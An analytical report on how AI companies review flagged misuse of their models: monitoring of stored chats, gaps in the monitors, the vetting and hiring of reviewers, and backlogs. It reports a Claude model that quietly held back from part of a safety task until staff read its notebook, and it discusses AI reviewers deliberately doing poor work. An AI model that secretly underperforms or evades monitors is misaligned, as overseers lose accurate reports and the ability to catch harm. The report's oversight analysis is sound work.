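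Other errors could hide misuse. About 10% of conversations on Claude's website and apps cover several topics, but each conversation goes into only one group, so a question about a toxin in a long chat about homework might not show up at all. In the 2024 tests, the group summary did not clearly describe about 3% of conversations, and those tests covered topics, not judgements about behaviour. A researcher looking for broad patterns can tolerate such errors, but a reviewer shouldn't ban anyone based on such a summary without at least checking the user's own words.

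### The scan of the contractors' chats

Anthropic let AI read first on a much larger scale after finding that its biology filters had been off for its contractors. The Next Web gives the figures from the August *Risk Report*. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message people had sent during the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same systems, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random.

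People therefore read 92 transcripts from a collection of 133 million exchanges. At a minute per exchange, reading everything would have taken about 1,100 people a year. The scan greatly reduced the number of transcripts people read, but apparently not the hazardous text in each, since The Next Web mentions no masking.

Anthropic set aside 1,135 of the 1,197 transcripts because its own teams or red-teamers had written them, and apparently read only the random 30 of these. That is a weak point, because Anthropic concluded that a job as a red-teamer would have been enough for an attacker. Even if 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20.

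The scan also cannot show how many dangerous transcripts Sonnet 5 missed, and The Next Web mentions no check of the unflagged transcripts. A contractor who asked for one harmless-looking step at a time might never have sent a message that looked high-risk. If the model read only what people typed, it could also have missed a vague question that received a dangerous answer.

Reading unflagged transcripts at random would help little. If 10 of 10 million were dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them. Anthropic would learn more by planting a few hundred invented transcripts, written by biologists to resemble real misuse, and counting how many the model flags. If it flagged 90% of them, Anthropic could expect it to miss roughly one in ten real cases of the same kind. The estimate would be too optimistic if real attackers were subtler than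 the biologists.

None of this makes it likely that a weapons project went unnoticed. But people read only 92 of the transcripts, and for the rest, the finding of "no clearly concerning misuse" depends on the model and on trust in the people who wrote them.

### Offline monitoring and who can see the content

Scanning stored conversations in this way is called *offline monitoring*. In 2025 Anthropic hoped it would show which bypasses people were using, but by February 2026 the company had de-emphasised it. Anthropic had not found the measure "actionable enough to prioritize" and did not explain why. Perhaps the real-time classifiers already blocked most of what offline monitoring would have found, or its alerts took too much human effort to resolve. Offline monitoring of the contractors' platforms could have exposed the missing filters earlier, unless the same software flag had turned off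 the monitoring too.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it previously did not retain. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, as when someone keeps rewording a forbidden request until one version gets through. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If automated systems flag a conversation, a small set of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records what they open.

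Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found even this hard to accept. In September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the conversations in their own cloud accounts and control the encryption keys. Anthropic's software still scans recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic promises that flags go straight to the customer and that "no human review by Anthropic employees is required". OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before, according to The Stack.

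The promise covers only human readers, since Anthropic's detection system still has to process the text wherever the customer stores it. Fully automated review is optional, and a customer that does not choose it presumably stays under the June rules, with Anthropic's approved reviewers. If the customer does choose it, people can still read the flagged text, but they work for the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers at regulated firms that they are now responsible for staffing the alert queue.

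This clearly improves confidentiality, because a bank's own staff are already allowed to see its secrets, but the benefit is less clear for weapons information. A hundred customers with five reviewers each would have 500 possible readers, whom Anthropic has not vetted. Few would see a biology flag, and those who did might not know how to interpret it. The arrangement also assumes that the customer will act on a flag about its own employee, and it would fail if the customer were the threat.

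Anthropic accepts in its announcement that a person who looks at a flag "still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives".

### Whether AI can replace human readers

Some of the best public figures on missed cases come from Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, a related task that doesn't involve misuse by customers. According to thezvi, Claude models check what the agents have done, a second stage filters out likely false alarms and summarises the rest, and researchers read about 50 cases a week. The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also threw out most of the real problems.

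Suppose a review queue receives 20 real cases and 18,500 false alarms. A filter like this would leave 100 of the false alarms. If it also kept half of the real cases, a reader would find one in every 11 exchanges instead of one in every 926. The reader's job would be manageable and exposure would fall, but the filter would have removed ten real cases. A company can accept that loss if the same problem will soon turn up again, as a faulty agent's behaviour often does. The loss is much harder to accept if one of those cases is a weapons project that triggers only one flag.

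False alarms have a different remedy. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%. The company rewrote the classifier's rules on forbidden and allowed content, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. A better model applying the old rules would have kept blocking many of the same harmless requests, because the rules were too broad and people had to decide what they should allow.

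People also have to label examples, or at least check the labels, whenever a company trains or tests a classifier. Synthetic examples can reduce this work, as they did for the nuclear classifier. But real borderline exchanges show how users phrase things, and a company that stopped reading them would gradually understand its own traffic less well. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may have this drawback because Anthropic will learn less about which flags were wrong unless customers tell it.

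AI reviewers should be compared with human reviewers, who also make mistakes. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faults in its *training environments*, the practice tasks on which it trains its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A misuse team could similarly require a written reason whenever a reviewer overrules a serious warning from the AI.

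A more unusual worry is that an AI reader might deliberately do the job badly without saying so. Thezvi describes a similar case from an Anthropic safety experiment. Claude agreed to refine known ways of producing training data that makes models misbehave, but held back from inventing new ones. Staff discovered this three days later when they read its notebook.

That experiment did not involve misuse review. A model that sorts flagged exchanges helps prevent attacks, so it may have less reason to hold back. But it also has to handle weapons material and report on private conversations, and a model might object to either. Planted test cases would reveal poor work whatever its cause, provided the model could not tell them from real ones.

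Even an accurate AI reader can't be held accountable for its decisions. This matters little when it blocks a single answer, because the user can rephrase the question or complain. But a ban can cut someone off from a tool they need for work, and a report to the police can bring officers to an innocent person's door. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for the number of referrals. Without knowing how many cases OpenAI considered, or how many referrals proved justified, outsiders can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few.

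That is little more than two a day, however, which is few enough for people to read. Leaving these decisions to AI would save OpenAI almost no work, and each mistake could be serious. Whoever approves a referral should see the user's own words and the pattern of behaviour, and be able to defend the decision if the user appeals. That person will seldom need to see the recipe, so AI can mask it and still leave the decision to them.

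## How security requirements delay a larger review team

Exchanges that need a human reader can multiply faster than a company can hire reviewers, even after AI has closed the easy cases. Vetting, secure rooms and the other precautions lengthen the wait for new staff. Some of the wait is unrelated to security, because spam reviewers also need interviews and training.

### Where the time goes

The table separates the delays that security adds from those of ordinary hiring. The table is inferred from how hiring works, because AI companies do not publish their timetables.

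| Step | Cause | Can it overlap with other steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising and interviews | Ordinary hiring | Partly, but vetting needs a named candidate |
| A narrower pool of candidates | Security | No, it lengthens the search itself |
| Vetting | Security | Yes, with training on invented exchanges |
| Replacing rejected candidates | Security | Yes, if the company makes more offers than it has posts |
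| Training in the rules | Ordinary hiring | Yes, until the trainee needs real exchanges |
| Secure rooms and devices | Mostly security | Yes, the company can order them before it has hired anyone |
| Vendor audit | Security | Yes, with recruitment, but the vendor's staff cannot start until it ends |
| Slower hand-offs between readers | Security | No, they add time to every case |

If recruitment takes five weeks and training takes four, a company without security requirements gets new reviewers in nine weeks. Adding 13 weeks of vetting extends this to 22 weeks if each step follows the last, or 18 weeks if training happens during vetting. In the second case, a shorter training course would not let reviewers start sooner, because they would still be waiting for approval.

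*Building AI Surge Capacity*, by the research institute LawAI, examines how the US government could bring in outside AI experts quickly during a crisis. Setting up a new federal employee's computer, phone and accounts normally takes a few weeks, according to the paper. An AI company can prepare the equipment and accounts, as well as the secure room, while it is still interviewing reviewers. It can also split 90 reviewers into three equal shifts, so that the room needs only 30 desks.

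Security requirements can also reduce the number of people who are eligible to apply. In its job advert *Abuse Investigator*, OpenAI sought someone to investigate biological misuse and "review content for enforcement decisions". Applicants had to be US citizens and able to hold a security clearance.

The staff who run the checks may be overstretched too. Charnock and colleagues point out that security measures for outside evaluators take up staff time, and that employees with the right experience may have no time to spare. The same could happen to a security team that vets new reviewers while monitoring existing ones. In US government vetting, cases triggered by alerts about people who had already passed joined the same queue as newcomers' investigations. The number of these alert cases pending rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability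 Council.

### An illustrative team

The figures in this example are invented. Each day, 400 exchanges need human review, and each takes 20 minutes. A reviewer who reads for six hours a day gets through 18, so the company needs 23 reviewers. The volume doubles every two months.

| New staff start | Exchanges a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 400 | 23 |
| In two months | 800 | 45 |
| In four months | 1,600 | 89 |
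| In five months | about 2,260 | 126 |

A company that can add staff in two months has to find 22 more people, but if security requirements extend that to five months, it has to find 103. Some candidates will also fail the vetting. If the vetting rejected 16% of them, the same share of honest people that the polygraph rejected in the earlier example, the company would have to make 123 offers to fill 103 posts.

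Meanwhile, unread exchanges pile up. If the volume rose to 800 a day and stayed there, 23 reviewers could read 414 of them, and the backlog would grow by about 390 a day. After a month, reviewers who read exchanges in order of arrival would be four weeks behind. If the volume kept doubling, the backlog would reach about 9,800 after two months and 99,000 after five. The 126 reviewers who started then could read only that day's new exchanges. Clearing the backlog within a month would take another 184 reviewers.

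Halving the escalation rate, the share of exchanges sent to a person, would cut the daily volume to 200, and it would take two months to return to 400. After five months, the company would need 63 reviewers instead of 126. This helps only if the exchanges that no longer reach a person are harmless, and an AI reader can misjudge that.

Slower hand-offs increase the number of reviewers needed. If approvals and masked files added five minutes to each exchange, the company would need 28 reviewers now and 158 in five months. Unlike the delay from vetting, this one continues after a reviewer starts work.

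It is hard to say how realistic 400 a day is. In a study of attackers' techniques, Anthropic (2026) analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse over a year, or two to three a day. The study included only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment, and reviewers presumably also read many exchanges that never lead to a ban.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Each of the responses below saves time by moving a risk or a cost to someone.

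| Response | New risk or cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Vet people before the need arises | Paying for people who turn out not to be needed | The company |
| Share a vetted pool | One vetting mistake affects several companies | The member companies and the public |
| Give new staff low-hazard queues first | A dangerous exchange reaches the wrong queue | The public |
| Use provisional access | Someone whom full vetting would reject reads hazardous material | The public |
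| Restrict the model until reviewers are ready | Scientists lose help with legitimate work | Users, and rival companies that users turn to |

LawAI suggests that the government keep "zero-hour" contractors, experts who pass the checks in advance, stay in their usual jobs and charge only for the hours they work. The US disaster agency FEMA already signs contracts for goods and services before disasters happen. An AI company could likewise vet university virologists before it needs them, which adds no risk of a leak until they start reading. But the company might overestimate how many it will need. If it prepared 126 reviewers and the volume levelled off at 800 a day, it would have 81 too many. Vetting also goes out of date. A contractor's employee who has had no access to classified information for more than 24 months needs a new clearance.

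If several companies accepted the same checks, they could share a pool of vetted reviewers, who could move between them quickly. Moving a vetted person within the US Department of War takes up to two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. LawAI reports that moves between agencies can take weeks or months, partly because agencies disagree about matters such as past drug use. According to ClearanceJobs, an unresolved alert about someone can also halt their move to a new contract, and employers cannot reliably predict how long the halt will last. A shared pool would therefore save time only if the companies agreed on one standard in advance and dealt with alerts promptly.

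Even a good pool might be too small when companies needed it most. If a new bypass worked on several models, every member would want the same experts at the same time. LawAI also warns that employers may resist lending staff during a crisis, when they most need that expertise themselves.

New reviewers can start on fraud or spam, or on exchanges with the dangerous passages masked, while their vetting continues. If one exchange in ten is hazardous, the 23 existing reviewers could cover all the hazardous ones until total volume reached about 4,100 exchanges a day, nearly seven months away. But they would then read nothing else, so each would see far more dangerous material than before. Also, at 800 exchanges a day, sorting software that misdirected 5% of the hazardous ones would send four a day to reviewers whose vetting was incomplete.

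**Provisional access.** Most people in federal vetting can start work early, after a preliminary decision based on clean forms, fingerprints and the checks most likely to reveal a problem. In high-risk cases from January to March 2026, that decision took an average of 23 days and the final one took 148, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Someone could therefore work for about four months before the final decision. One of LawAI's experts said some agencies restrict these people's work so heavily that the early start is of little use.

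An AI company would have to decide whether reviewers with provisional access could read hazardous exchanges. If they could, and each of the 103 newcomers had a 0.6% chance of failing full vetting, the rate at which the FBI rejects select-agent applicants, there would be a 46% chance of letting in at least one unsuitable person. Most people who fail such a check would have done no harm, but if one did intend harm, withdrawing access could not undo what that person had read.

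A company can also withhold a model's riskiest functions until it has enough reviewers. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that frontier biological capabilities are safe to offer only through programmes for trusted users. Restriction reduces the harm a user can do while their case waits for review. For example, classifiers stopped the bird-flu researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models for the work, so all of it took place on the company's weakest class of models.

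Restricting access to trusted users doesn't remove the need for vetting, because somebody has to check those users. It can also push misuse elsewhere. In the chikungunya case, the reseller platform automatically sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

### Whether security is the bottleneck

Government security checks can delay people for months. GAO found that agencies missed their targets for nearly every phase of the clearance process, and that initial Top Secret clearances took longer on average in fiscal year 2025 than in 2022.

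These delays can be reduced, however. The number of background investigations pending at DCSA fell from 259,000 in summer 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Its *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) describes investigations in early 2026 as the fastest in over a decade. By June the queue had grown again, to 121,000 by one official count and more than 152,000 by another. GAO found errors in 36 of the 42 official waiting-time statistics it sampled, according to *DCSA Processing Times* (2026), an article on a recruitment site.

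Faulty applications explain little of the delay. Between April and June 2026, 2.9% of cases came back because of problems such as missing fingerprints, and each took 12.5 days to fix. That adds about a third of a day to the average across all cases. The main constraint seems to be the number of people available to investigate and decide, and an AI company can hire more vetting staff more easily than virologists.

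Ordinary hiring can be just as slow. LawAI found that even the government's expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and it counts clearances as a further obstacle. Many hiring managers also lack the technical knowledge to judge AI specialists. Even without the security checks, hiring these experts would have taken more than a few days.

In the documents discussed here, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says that vetting has left it short of reviewers. OpenAI's trouble in 2025 seems to have had other causes. According to The Decoder, executives told staff that the models should not refuse too often because they feared blocking health researchers. More reviewers might have found more of the dangerous answers sooner, but the models would have kept producing them.

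Anthropic grew to 50,000 contractors without much security. Its vetting was weak and it had no biology classifiers, so it avoided the delay but took on a risk that it did not notice for eleven months.

Other explanations fit the evidence at least as well, including a shortage of people with the right skills. Another job advert, OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, calls for "broad and deep" expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, along with operational judgement and an adversarial mindset. Somebody who checks dangerous answers for accuracy needs similar knowledge. Restricting a job to citizens for security reasons makes the shortage worse, but it would exist anyway.

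Cost also affects the size of the team. At the hourly rate in Mondo's advert, 126 full-time reviewers would cost more than $25 million a year. General reviewers would cost much less, and a company that can train frontier models could probably afford either. It may still prefer to spend the money on something else, and an outsider who saw only a small team and a long queue couldn't tell whether security requirements or spending choices were the cause.

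Poor classifiers could matter more than any of these. Anthropic's blocked biology requests on Claude Fable 5 fell by 85% after the company rewrote its rules. If the illustrative review queue shrank by the same proportion, that would offset almost five and a half months of growth, more than the three months that security adds. Not all blocked requests go to reviewers, so the real queue could shrink by much less.

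A company could use its own records to find out what is limiting the size of its review team. If successful candidates are waiting for approval, security requirements are delaying hiring. If posts stay empty for lack of applicants, expertise is scarce, and if reviewers spend most of their time dismissing false alarms, the classifiers need improving. Outsiders don't have these records, but security is most likely to be the main constraint for the few specialists and investigators who see complete exchanges, because they need the most thorough checks and are the hardest to replace.

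### Slow enforcement against a leak

The harm a backlog does depends on how quickly users can act. In one of the cyber cases Anthropic describes, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who opened the exchange the next morning would have been too late even without a backlog, so only automatic blocking could have helped. In another case, attackers used a stolen key to an AI service for roughly three weeks. A reviewer who caught this within a few days could have prevented some of the damage.

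Biology projects usually take longer, but a single task may not. One customer of a reseller used Claude to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. A four-week wait gives such a user time to move on to the next stage. It also hurts honest scientists whose accounts the company has suspended pending a decision.

Companies can limit this harm by reading the most serious cases first and by acting on grounds that are easier to establish. Anthropic could not determine whether some of the biology research was legitimate and erred on the side of caution, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. It banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, a violation a reviewer can confirm without knowing toxicology.

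For the illustrative team, the three extra months needed for security add about 89,000 exchanges to the backlog. If one in 10,000 is a serious attempt to cause harm, about nine such attempts go unread for longer. At the earlier rate of one malicious person in 10,000, the 103 newcomers would include 0.01 malicious people on average, and vetting that caught 80% of them would stop about 0.008. With these invented figures, the wait would be justified only if a malicious reviewer did more than 1,000 times as much harm as a delayed attempt. If automatic safeguards had already stopped eight of the nine attempts, the ratio would fall to a little over 100.

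For fraud cases or masked exchanges, even the lower ratio is hard to believe, so new reviewers should be able to start after basic checks. But full vetting is worth a delay of several months before anyone opens the file of confirmed failures, because one leaked bypass could help many attackers, and the company may not discover the leak in time to repair the model. If the team of 126 kept the proportions of the tiered design, only about 19 people would wait that long.
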